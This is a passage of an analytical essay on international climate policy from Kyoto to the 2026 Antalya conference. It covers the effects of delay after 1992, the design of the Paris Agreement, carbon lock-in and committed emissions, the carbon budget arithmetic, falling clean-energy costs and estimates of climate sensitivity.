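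David Victor argued in *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) that emission allowances were worth so much that governments would struggle to agree how to divide them. He also thought international law was too weak to stop a country from selling too many allowances and then withdrawing from the treaty. In *Time to Ditch Kyoto* (2007), Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner blamed diplomats for copying the ozone treaty and other agreements on simpler problems. They wanted a huge increase in energy research, and they wanted efforts to cut emissions to focus on the fewer than 20 countries that produced most of them.

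Supporters of the protocol answered that companies would not invest in cutting emissions without binding limits. The IPCC's *International cooperation* (Patt, Rajamani and colleagues, 2022) later gave them some support. It credits Kyoto with avoiding substantial emissions, building countries' capacity to measure their greenhouse gases, starting carbon markets and increasing investment in cleaner technology. Some of these are the institutions that Jacoby and his co-authors wanted to build first.

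The disagreement was partly about emphasis. Jacoby and his co-authors accepted that companies do more research when the market rewards it, and that trial limits could have lasting value. They complained that politicians called for research while the richest countries spent little on it. Bush's 2001 policy resembled their advice but left out the market incentive, so it was a poor test of their idea. Kyoto was also a weak test of near-term targets, because meeting its limits required so little effort from the members as a group.

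The critics were right that cuts by rich countries alone could not stabilise the climate. That is a reason to include other countries, but it doesn't show that rich countries should have waited for better technology before setting limits.

### What the delay after 1992 explains

The claim that delay made Kyoto weak is most convincing for the United States. By 1997 American emissions were about 10 per cent above their 1990 level, so a promise of 7 per cent below 1990 meant a cut of about 15 per cent from the 1997 level. If the country had held its emissions steady after 1992, the same promise would have required a cut about half as large. But growth in emissions does not explain the weak limits elsewhere. Total emissions in the members outside the former communist bloc were slightly lower in 1997 than in their base years.

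A target in 1992 probably would not have prevented the growth in American emissions either. Emissions kept rising after Clinton adopted a target in 1993, and other governments had been slow to act on theirs. A binding target would have been harder to ignore, but Canada later had one under the Kyoto Protocol and withdrew from the agreement.

Opposition seems to have hardened during the delay, although the Senate might well have rejected binding limits in 1992 too. It approved that year's convention without opposition, then voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution five years later. Between the two votes, the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for some of the largest American companies, campaigned against any targets at Berlin, as the encyclopedia article *Berlin Mandate* describes, and industry groups later paid for full-page newspaper advertisements. But the votes are not directly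 comparable, because the 1992 convention set no binding limits, and Republicans were already wary of such limits then.

The lost time is a better argument. Governments tightened the ozone treaty within three years of signing it because it already contained limits they could revise. Three years after the climate convention, they had only agreed, in Berlin, to start negotiating limits, and the first limits did not apply until 2008. The delay also gave developing countries a better reason to refuse commitments of their own. When American diplomats explained their proposals in Beijing in February 1997, a Chinese official replied that rich countries should first carry out the commitments they had already made.

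Still, most of what weakened Kyoto was already present in 1992. Countries were just as tempted then to leave emissions cuts to others, and economists have shown that this temptation makes a global agreement hard to reach. The 1992 convention also gave rich and poor countries different duties, as State Department officials reminded critics of the Berlin Mandate. A government that would not accept even a target without penalties in 1992 would hardly have accepted one with them.

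The Soviet surplus is the clearest evidence against the claim. A binding treaty signed in 1992 would probably have used 1990 as its base year too, and the collapse of Soviet industry would have produced the same spare allowances. Negotiators in 1997 could see the surplus before they set the limits, but they did not remove it.

Delay therefore made the American target harder to meet, but it probably wasn't the main reason the treaty was weak. A binding treaty in 1992 would most likely have had the same gaps, and the United States might still have stayed out. If its limits had started in 2000 instead of 2008 and had saved 0.7 billion tonnes a year, in line with Maamoun's estimate, the eight extra years would have saved less than 6 billion tonnes, or about two months of the world's carbon dioxide emissions at the 2012 rate. To achieve much more, an earlier treaty would have had to lead to stricter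 limits later, or make clean energy cheaper sooner.

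## Voluntary pledges from Copenhagen to Paris and since, 2009 to 2026

In Bali in December 2007, governments set the December 2009 Copenhagen conference as the deadline for agreeing on what should follow Kyoto's first round of limits. A useful treaty had to include both the United States and China, by then the world's largest emitter. Developing countries wanted rich countries to accept a second round of binding limits under the protocol. Japan, Canada and Russia would not do so unless the United States and China took on comparable duties.

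At Copenhagen, President Obama could offer only what Congress might pass. The House of Representatives had approved a cap on emissions in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. He offered to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020. That was only 3 or 4 per cent below 1990 levels, a weaker target than Clinton's negotiators had promised in Kyoto for a much earlier date. China offered to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent, which let its total emissions keep growing, and it resisted outside checks. The European Union promised a 20 per cent cut and offered to raise it to 30 per cent if others improved their offers, but they did not, and it kept its target at 20 per cent.

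On the last day, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a text of about three pages, the Copenhagen Accord. It contained a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, a promise that rich countries would mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, and blank tables in which countries could enter whatever targets they chose. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected that a small group had written it behind closed doors. The conference takes decisions by consensus, so it could only "take note" of the accord. A year later in Cancún, governments adopted most of its content. Bolivia objected again, but the Mexican chair ruled that one country could not stop everyone else.

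### How the Paris Agreement works

Governments agreed in Durban in 2011 to negotiate a new agreement that would apply to every country, and in Warsaw in 2013 to announce their own contributions before the final conference. By the time ministers met in Paris in December 2015, more than 180 countries had sent in a pledge. That left the negotiators with no targets to bargain over, only the rules around them:

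1. Each country sets its own target, its "nationally determined contribution". Nobody assigns the target or has to approve it.
2. Every five years the country submits a new pledge, which should go further than the last one.
3. Every two years it reports its emissions and its progress, and outside experts review the report.
4. Every five years, starting in 2023, all members review their combined progress in a "global stocktake". This assesses the group and does not grade individual countries. Members should use the result when they write their next pledges, due two years later.
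5. A country that misses its target pays no penalty. A committee of experts may take up some failures, such as not submitting a pledge at all, but it cannot punish anyone.

The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, and some of its duties are binding. Each country must make a pledge, pursue measures aimed at meeting it, and report its progress for other countries to see. It is not required to meet the pledge and faces no financial penalty for missing it.

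American law shaped this division. The Obama administration intended to join without Senate approval, which it could do only if the agreement created no new binding targets. On the last evening in Paris, its lawyers found "shall" where they had expected "should" in the clause on rich countries taking the lead with economy-wide emission targets. The conference secretariat read out the change to "should" among a list of technical corrections, and countries adopted the agreement.

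### American departures and returns

A US president, acting alone, can join or leave the Paris Agreement. Donald Trump announced the first American exit in June 2017. The agreement barred countries from giving notice until three years after it took effect, and an exit took effect a year after notice, so the United States left only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden began rejoining the agreement on his first day in office, and the country was back in after 107 days outside it. Biden promised to halve emissions by 2030 compared with 2005. Trump ordered the second exit on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and this time the United States was out within about a year.

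In January 2026 Trump withdrew the United States from the 1992 convention, the IPCC and 64 other organisations. According to the National Security Archive, no country had ever tried to leave the convention before. The IPCC is not a treaty, so leaving it mainly means sending no more delegates or money. Leaving the convention raises a constitutional question, because the Senate approved it by 92 votes to 0 and critics argue that one person cannot undo that approval. The US Constitution contains no rule for ending a treaty, and presidents have often ended treaties by themselves. When senators challenged President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to do so.

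The same gap in the law makes it unclear how the United States could return to the convention. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 approval still stands, so a later president could rejoin with a signature. Others think rejoining would require a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, which looks unattainable. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so if a new vote is required, the United States may be unable to rejoin the agreement as quickly as it did in 2021.

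The American withdrawal seems to have done more damage to diplomacy than to the projections. Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who score governments' climate policies, estimates in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming by 2100. American governors' aides, local officials and members of Congress attended the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, as observers, but their national government took no part in the negotiations, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026).

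### Pledges and projected warming in 2026

New pledges, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025. By that September only 60 countries had submitted or announced one, according to the Mail & Guardian. By 9 November 2026 the number was 163, according to a draft decision for the Antalya conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). That is about five in six of the agreement's members. Most governments therefore made the pledge the agreement requires, many of them more than a year late.

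The pledges are modest. UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that full delivery would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would take a cut of 45 per cent. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports a lower estimate from the UN climate office, which found that the plans of 154 countries with 71 per cent of the world's emissions add up to a cut of 6 per cent, or 9 per cent if countries also meet the targets that depend on foreign help. The two estimates differ mostly because of their starting points. The climate office seems to measure from 2019, and if emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year after that, its figures amount to cuts of roughly 10 to 13 per cent from 2025.

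UNEP publishes a projection every year of how warm the planet will be by 2100.

| UNEP report | If countries meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.2°C | – |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The 2019 figure is from Scoop's *UN emissions report*, those for 2024 and 2025 are from the abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the last row is from The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). Small year-to-year changes mean little. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. The Brussels Times attributes the worse figure in 2026 to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. Rogelj (2026), who co-wrote the UNEP report, mainly blames American policy. But if removing the American targets adds less than 0.1°C, as Climate Action Tracker calculates,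 the revised estimates probably matter at least as much.

The gap in 2035 between the pledges and a path to 1.5°C looks smaller because UNEP changed the path, not because of real progress. The gap is 16 billion tonnes a year, but it would be 25 billion under the path UNEP used in 2025. That path assumed that emissions would start to fall in 2020. They didn't, so UNEP replaced it with an easier one that allows more warming.

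Projected warming under existing policies has fallen by more than a degree since the Paris Agreement, which is a very large improvement. Dawn reports that the world was on course for around 4°C when governments signed the agreement and for about 2.8°C under the policies of 2025. The Antalya draft instead compares "more than 4 °C according to some projections" with about 2.6°C now. This overstates the improvement, because the first figure assumes no new policies and the second assumes that every government keeps its word.

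Emissions growth has slowed too, but emissions have not yet begun to fall. They grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Had they kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher that year. Over the last decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion.

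### What governments could not agree in Antalya

The Antalya conference ran two days late and was the longest in the history of the talks. Its presidents, Turkey and Australia, wanted a "pact" to sum up the political result. The final text made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, and the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it.

Accounts differ on who wrecked the pact. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out unless the pact mentioned a move away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries. The EU claimed the support of 130 countries, but they count more than 100 developing countries that did not support it. Those numbers can't both be right, since the talks have fewer than 200 members. *The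 UN Climate Summit Has Failed* (Fox, 2026), published in a newsletter for American Catholics, blames Saudi Arabia and Russia for refusing the fossil fuel language in the first place. Both accounts are compatible with the consensus rule, which lets either side block a text it dislikes. Some of the keenest governments blocked the Antalya pact because they thought it too weak, whereas the few that blocked the Copenhagen accord had been left out of writing it.

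*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that delegates settled 36 agenda items, including work on funding for adaptation. More important for judging the Paris design, they could not agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, the programme for raising ambition, or reform of how they make decisions, and they put all three off to the next conference. Carbon Brief reports that around 80 countries, acting outside the formal talks and so without needing consensus, signed up to a goal of getting 35 per cent of the energy people use from electricity by 2035.

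### A bad bargain or the best one available?

Critics and defenders of the Paris Agreement can agree that nearly every government joined because joining demanded so little. Critics think that waiting for everyone fixed ambition at a level the most reluctant governments could accept. Health Policy Watch quotes UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, as saying in 2025 that countries had had three attempts to deliver on their Paris promises and "each time they have landed off target". Defenders reply that governments would have accepted nothing stronger, and that projected warming fell anyway. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in that fall, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

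Both sides accept that projected warming has fallen, so a better test of the pledges is whether they make governments do things they would not have done otherwise. The critics have the stronger evidence on this. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, so the targets add almost nothing to what governments are already doing. Even this comparison favours the targets, because where a country's target is weaker than its current policies, the researchers use the policies instead. Rogelj adds that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets that allow emissions well above where they were heading anyway.

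Climate Action Tracker projects 2.1°C of warming if countries also keep their binding long-term promises, such as reaching net zero emissions around mid-century. But this half-degree reduction depends on politicians who have yet to take office, the same weakness that Tol found in economists' plans for steep cuts later.

The designers of the five-year cycle hoped that each round of pledges would lower projected warming. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies is no lower than it was in 2021, and the group says that good and bad policies cancelled out over those five years. UNEP found that the pledges submitted since its 2025 report made a negligible difference. This round was supposed to respond to the first global stocktake, so its failure is evidence against the cycle. But it coincided with an American exit, and one failed round doesn't prove that the cycle can never work.

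The defenders have a stronger case on what else was possible. Governments tried binding limits again in Kyoto's second period, and Japan and Russia declined them. The American Senate had rejected even a much cheaper domestic law. The second American departure did not lead to a mass exit, since most of the remaining members submitted new pledges, many of them after Trump had ordered the departure. An agreement with stricter obligations might have lost more members, though nobody can know how many.

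It is harder to say how much of the fall in projected warming the Paris Agreement caused. Almost every country joined, so economists can't compare members with non-members as they could for Kyoto. UNEP finds evidence that national climate policies reduce emissions, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimists forecast. But governments might have adopted those policies without a pledge to the UN, and cheap solar panels sell well even where governments pay the agreement little attention. The projections fell most in the years around and after 2015, which is consistent with some effect from the agreement but equally consistent with falling prices.

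The critics also conflate two kinds of ambition. Consensus limits what governments can demand of each other, such as detailed rules for pledges or a date for ending coal, and it kept these common duties weak. It does not limit what a country can promise on its own, because no other country has to approve the pledge. If Indonesia or Canada sets a weak target, the reason is mostly domestic politics, which would have been the same in a smaller group with majority voting.

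### How much the earlier delay explains

Most of the Paris design is older than the delay or would probably have emerged without it. Japan proposed self-set pledges with review in 1991. Such pledges were attractive because the United States disliked binding targets, and it disliked them as strongly in 1991 as later. The consensus rule dates from the convention's first years, when members could not agree on a voting rule and oil exporters were among those opposing majority decisions. The convention's rules of procedure are still a draft. Members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote. The lack of penalties partly reflects experience, since Canada had shown in 2011 that a country facing a penalty can simply leave.

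Over time, the list of countries that had to be in the agreement changed. In 1992 China emitted about half as much carbon dioxide as the United States, and limits on rich countries alone could have covered most of the problem for a while. By 2009 China emitted far more, and a treaty without it made little sense. Negotiators then needed rules that both the Chinese and US governments could accept, and those were bound to be loose. But early limits on rich countries would hardly have stopped China's growth, so negotiators would have faced this problem eventually, whatever governments had signed in Rio.

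Delay also left a grievance that has lasted for decades. The Antalya draft includes a complaint that rich countries fell short before 2020, and a proposal for ministers to meet about those shortfalls at every conference from 2027. It cites the cuts of 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 that the IPCC had once indicated for developed countries, which they did not achieve. Governments never adopted the draft, which was partly a collection of everyone's demands, so it is evidence only of what some of them wanted. Still, China was making a similar complaint in 1997.

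The delay explains why the world is so far from the temperature goal much better than it explains the form of the agreement. "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences," says Anne Olhoff, another author of the UNEP report, in *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026). Some of that postponement came after Paris. UNEP thought warming could peak as low as about 1.6°C if deep cuts began in 2020. With a start in 2025, the lowest achievable peak is 1.7 to 1.8°C.

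## What was built while governments waited

In 2012, the last year of Kyoto's first round of limits, companies around the world opened fossil-fuel power stations that would emit about 19 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 40 years. The trade site Power Technology reports this estimate by researchers at Princeton and the University of California, Irvine. All the power stations running that year emitted 14 billion tonnes. If the protocol saved 0.7 billion tonnes a year, as the more favourable studies suggest, its savings over five years were less than a fifth of what the power stations opened in 2012 are expected to emit.

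The world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 1992. It will emit 38.2 billion in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Coal-fired power stations had a combined capacity of a little over 1,000 gigawatts in 2000 and have more than 2,000 today. (One gigawatt is roughly one large plant.)

### How a country gets stuck with fossil fuels

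Petrol cars won out even though engineers in 1885 thought petrol engines were noisier, dirtier and more dangerous than steam or electric ones. Petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, towns closed the horse troughs where steam cars took on water, and a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race persuaded the manufacturer Olds to switch to petrol. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better, and roads and filling stations spread to serve them. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) uses this history to show that a technology can get ahead partly by luck and then improve because it is ahead. He argues that industrial economies are locked into fossil fuels in the same way, through machines and institutions that developed together.

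*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes lock-in through equipment, institutions and habits. Equipment creates lock-in because its owner has already paid for it. Suppose electricity costs $60 a unit from a new coal plant, $45 from a new solar farm and $30 from an existing coal plant, whose owner now pays only for fuel and upkeep. A country with no power stations will build the solar farm, but one that built the coal plant five years ago will keep it. The paper cites estimates that replacing an existing coal plant early could take a carbon tax of up to $100 a tonne, and that replacing a petrol car could take more than $1,000 a tonne.

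Institutional lock-in is often deliberate. Fossil fuel companies can't use their pipelines and refineries for anything else, so they lobby for rules that protect these fuels, then use the profits to lobby further. Habits also change slowly, partly because buildings and streets shape them, and a street plan can outlast several generations of power stations.

Unruh used lock-in to explain why governments had not taken even precautionary steps by 2000. If he was right, lock-in was both a cause and a result of the delay. A binding treaty in 1992 would then have met much of the same resistance, because rich countries already had their coal plants, suburbs and oil companies, although most of China's power stations had not been built yet.

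### Counting the emissions still to come

Committed emissions are what existing equipment will release if it runs for its normal life. Researchers calculate them by listing every plant, multiplying its remaining years by its yearly emissions, and adding up the results:

$$C=\sum_i (L_i-a_i)\,e_i$$

Here L is the normal lifetime of plant i, a is its age and e is its emissions per year. Seto and colleagues give a rule of thumb that 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity commit the world to about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over a 40-year life, one gigawatt therefore emits about 4.2 million tonnes a year. In 2018 the average Chinese coal plant was 11 years old, so each gigawatt of that age would emit about 120 million tonnes more. The average American coal plant was nearly 40 and by this method had almost nothing left to emit, although some plants run for more than 50 years.

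In 2010, Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews made the first global estimate of the carbon dioxide that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit over their remaining lives. The total was 496 billion tonnes, nearly half of it from power stations. Those emissions would bring total warming to about 1.3°C, so they concluded that the most dangerous equipment had not yet been built.

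Eight years later, companies had built much of it. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, repeated the count for equipment in use at the end of 2018 and found that it would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2 over its remaining life. Planned power stations would add another 188 billion. For an even chance or better of staying below 1.5°C, the world could emit only 420 to 580 billion tonnes. So in 2010 governments could still have met that goal by changing what companies built next, but by 2018 they also had to close existing plants early, run them less or capture their emissions. The IPCC's 2022 assessment gave almost the same figure for existing equipment, about 660 billion tonnes.

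These totals depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts and how much it is used. Tong and colleagues' estimates range from about 200 to almost 1,500 billion tonnes, based on lifetimes of 20 to 60 years and different rates of use. Closing plants five years early would cut emissions by 70 to 100 billion tonnes.

Closing them may also cost less than the word "committed" suggests. Power stations and industrial plants account for 519 billion of the 658 billion tonnes but only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion that all the equipment is worth, or roughly $10 of equipment per tonne. The country would still have to build replacements, which is why the tax needed to close a coal plant is much higher.

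### China's building boom and a treaty for rich countries

Committed emissions grew by 9 per cent a year between 2002 and 2014, while China industrialised. By 2018 equipment in China accounted for 41 per cent of the world's committed emissions, and 79 per cent of the country's fossil-fuel generating capacity had opened after 2004. In the United States and the European Union, committed emissions had been shrinking since 2006.

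A 1992 treaty would have bound only rich countries, as Kyoto did, so it could not have stopped this directly. The focus on rich countries was reasonable at the time. The countries the convention listed as developed had 22 per cent of the world's people and had produced 61 per cent of all emissions up to then, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*. But the American and European equipment in Tong's count was committed to only 106 billion tonnes of emissions. Even if all of it had vanished by 2018, equipment in the rest of the world would still have been committed to 552 billion, close to the top of the range for 1.5°C.

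Limits on rich countries could even have made China's boom bigger by encouraging steelmakers and other heavy energy users to move there. Unlike the ozone treaty, the climate treaties had no trade restrictions to discourage such moves.

The treaty could still have helped by making clean energy cheap before the boom. China built most of its coal plants when solar power was far too expensive to compete. If rich countries had brought the price down ten years sooner, some of those plants might never have been worth building. To do that, rich countries would have had to buy solar panels, but a national emissions target gives a government little reason to buy expensive equipment. Britain's switch to gas and Germany's plant closures in the east were much cheaper ways to meet a target, and neither lowered the price of solar panels.

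China now produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. Estimates differ on whether its emissions have stopped growing. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) puts them 0.23 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024, though 11.6 per cent above 2019. The Global Carbon Project found that they were still growing slowly in both years and expects them to fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026.

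### How waiting steepens the cuts

The carbon budget is the roughly fixed total of carbon dioxide the world can still emit while staying within a given temperature limit. The Global Carbon Project estimated the budget remaining from January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The world emitted 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025, including emissions from deforestation and other land use.

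Suppose emissions were E last year and from now on fall by the same fraction r every year. The total from now on is

$$E(1-r)+E(1-r)^2+\dots=\frac{E(1-r)}{r}$$

Setting this equal to the budget B gives the yearly cut that just uses it up:

$$r=\frac{E}{B+E}$$

For 2°C and a start in 2026, r is 42.8 divided by 1,097.8, or 3.9 per cent a year.

Finding the cuts for an earlier start requires adding back what people have emitted since. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Global Warming Fact* (2014) gives 743 billion tonnes of industrial emissions from 1988 to 2014. Subtracting about 90 billion for the years before 1992, then adding about 400 billion for 2015 to 2025 and 190 billion for land use, gives roughly 1,250 billion tonnes since the start of 1992. That is nearly half of all human emissions since 1850, judging by the total in Evans (2021), *Which countries are historically responsible for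 climate change?* About 660 billion tonnes of it came after 2009. Yearly emissions were around 29 billion tonnes in 1991 and 38 billion in 2009.

| Limit | Yearly cut if cuts start in 1992 | In 2010 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2.0% | 4.4% | 20% |
| 1.7°C | 1.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| 2°C | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.9% |

If emissions had fallen by 2 per cent every year from 1992, they would have halved by now. For comparison, fossil emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy because of the pandemic, and a year later they had risen most of the way back.

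The first column relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1992 was proposing a limit of 1.5°C. Poorer countries were never going to accept immediate cuts, so rich countries would have had to cut much faster than 2 per cent a year to offset rising emissions elsewhere. The calculations also leave out removing carbon dioxide from the air later, which would allow gentler cuts if it worked at a large scale.

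In 2019 the UN Environment Programme made a similar comparison of the cuts needed by 2030 for all greenhouse gases. For 1.5°C, governments would have needed to cut emissions by 3.3 per cent a year starting in 2010, but by 7.6 per cent a year starting in 2020. For 2°C the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 per cent. Tong and colleagues calculated that if nobody had built another device that burns fossil fuels after 2018, emissions would have fallen by about 10 per cent a year as the existing ones wore out. Staying below 1.5°C would have required a fall of about 13 per cent a year.

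Scientists still disagree about the size of the budget. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts it at 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Its estimate did not shrink over a year in which people emitted about 42 billion tonnes, because scientists revised their estimate of human-caused warming. If the budget is 130 billion tonnes instead of 170 billion, the yearly cut needed from 2026 rises from 20 to 25 per cent. The same correction would have changed the yearly cut needed from 1992 by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An early start would have let governments tolerate scientific errors that now make a large difference, but they used up that margin by waiting for better estimates.

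### What a decade of delay costs

In 2014 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers pooled the results of published economic models and found that each decade of delay raised the cost of reaching a given climate target by about 40 per cent on average. The same year, the IPCC estimated that if governments put off further emissions cuts until 2030, costs between 2030 and 2050 would be 28 to 44 per cent higher, depending on how far emissions had risen by 2030.

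At 40 per cent a decade, a bill of $100 becomes $274 after three decades. Applying this rate to the years since 1992 would be wrong, because most of the models were used for projections starting in the 2000s or later. They did not cover a time when the only clean alternatives to coal were nuclear plants, dams and very expensive solar panels.

The average is also too low because it leaves out the worst cases: a model that can't reach a strict target after a long delay produces no cost estimate. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that governments stick to the target however expensive it gets. If they relax it, they spend less on emissions cuts but pay for more damage. The council estimated separately that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost about 0.9 per cent of world output every year, but damage estimates are less reliable than estimates of the cost of cuts. The White House also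 had a reason to like these results, since it was defending new limits on power stations at the time.

Seto and colleagues cite another measure of the penalty for delay, one that doesn't use prices. The world economy emitted about 360 grams of carbon dioxide for each dollar of output. In half of several thousand scenarios, the limit for new growth was between 33 and 73 grams per dollar if warming was to stay below 2°C. Each year of delay lowered the limit by 20 to 50 grams, so in some scenarios waiting one or two years would have ruled out any growth that emitted carbon dioxide.

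### Why clean energy became cheap

In the 1990s, economists who favoured later emissions cuts correctly predicted that alternatives to fossil fuels would become cheaper. Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 per cent and from onshore wind farms by about 70 per cent. Battery packs also became about 90 per cent cheaper. In 2024 renewables made up 92 per cent of the world's new power capacity, according to the Production Gap Report, a regular comparison of governments' fossil-fuel plans with their climate goals.

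But they were right to recommend waiting only if prices would have fallen without early buyers, and a chart of prices can't settle that. Suppose costs fall with experience, so that c, the cost of a panel, depends on x, the number ever made:

$$c=a\,x^{-b}$$

If cumulative production x grows at a steady rate g, then x is proportional to $e^{gt}$, and the cost falls in proportion to $e^{-bgt}$. The chart would look the same if prices fell at a fixed rate each year regardless of production. Solar production grew at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the data fit both explanations. Lower prices can also increase production, since cheaper panels sell better.

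Researchers therefore have to look at what changed inside the factories. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT studied why the cost of solar panels fell between 1980 and 2012. They estimated how much came from changes such as better cells, cheaper silicon and larger factories, and then asked what had caused each change. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, because sales paid for bigger factories and for companies' own research. Publicly funded research also mattered, especially before 2001.

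The history fits their estimate. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. Germany's support for renewables goes back to the 1970s and grew after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, according to Seto and colleagues. In 2000, a German law guaranteed solar panel owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and Chinese companies built factories to supply the new customers. When European demand weakened after 2011, the Chinese government bought panels at home. China now makes more than half of the world's solar panels, according to Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout report says* (2025).

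Batteries are better evidence for waiting. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras, and for almost 20 years buyers of laptops and phones paid for improvements for reasons unrelated to the climate. A government that waited for better batteries got much of this early progress free. Electric car buyers paid for much of the later progress, many with the help of subsidies in places such as California, Norway and China.

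Individual countries benefited from waiting to adopt solar power because others adopted it early. A country that bought its first panels in 2020 paid a small fraction of what German households had paid in 2005. This makes the American position of the 1990s look shrewder than its critics admit, but waiting can't be advice for every country. The few governments that went first acted mostly through their own energy laws, and the climate treaties didn't require any of them to buy solar panels.

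Early buyers can also choose badly. Unruh cites light-water nuclear reactors as an apparently inferior design that became the standard, and Seto and colleagues attribute the reactors' dominance to government support. They add that silicon solar panels may be holding back perovskite, a newer material that could prove better and cheaper, because American research money goes mainly to silicon. Governments that wait avoid some of these mistakes. But silicon was good enough for Germany's purchases to make solar power competitive with coal, which a better panel could not have done without buyers.

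The German law created its own lock-in. Once solar companies and panel owners depended on the law, they lobbied to keep it, and traditional power companies failed to get it repealed. That failure reassured investors, who built more. In the United States, however, Nevada and some other states withdrew their clean energy subsidies after people had invested.

Growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now prevents about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Half of the emissions avoided by renewables and electric vehicles are in China, which also has the most young coal plants. Cheap solar power can reduce the hours those plants run, even though it can't remove them. Tong and colleagues found that running the world's power stations and factories at 9 percentage points less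 of their capacity would avoid about as many emissions as closing them five years early, or roughly two years of the world's emissions. So far, solar power has only slowed the growth of coal. The small fall in fossil emissions projected for 2026 comes mainly from oil, after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and coal emissions are still rising.

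## What climate science settled and whether agreement followed

A government that put off emission limits in 1992 until the science was firmer could have named two open questions, whether people were already warming the planet and how much it would warm. Scientists could say with confidence by about 2007 that people were warming it, but they did not narrow their estimate of how much it would warm until 2021.

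### The climate sensitivity range, 1979 to 2026

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by a little over 1°C. The full warming, called climate sensitivity, is higher because that first degree sets off other changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Clouds are much harder to predict because low ones reflect sunlight and high ones trap heat (Hausfather, 2018, *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*).

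In 1979, Jule Charney's panel had two global climate models for estimating how much a doubling of atmospheric CO2 would warm the planet. One gave 2°C and the other 4°C, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2020). The panel settled on "near 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C", as quoted in The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right*. The IPCC kept the resulting range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990, 1995 and 2001, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013.

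The 2013 change happened because two methods disagreed. Temperature records gave estimates of around 2°C, while models and studies of cloud physics gave higher ones. Scientists have since found reasons why estimates from the temperature record are too low. Pollution has offset some of the warming, and the ocean around Antarctica has hardly begun to warm, so melting sea ice there has yet to add its share of warming. Kate Marvel of NASA and her colleagues tested the temperature-record method on simulated histories from climate models, whose actual sensitivity they could measure. The models' actual sensitivity averaged 3.1°C, but the method gave 2.3°C.

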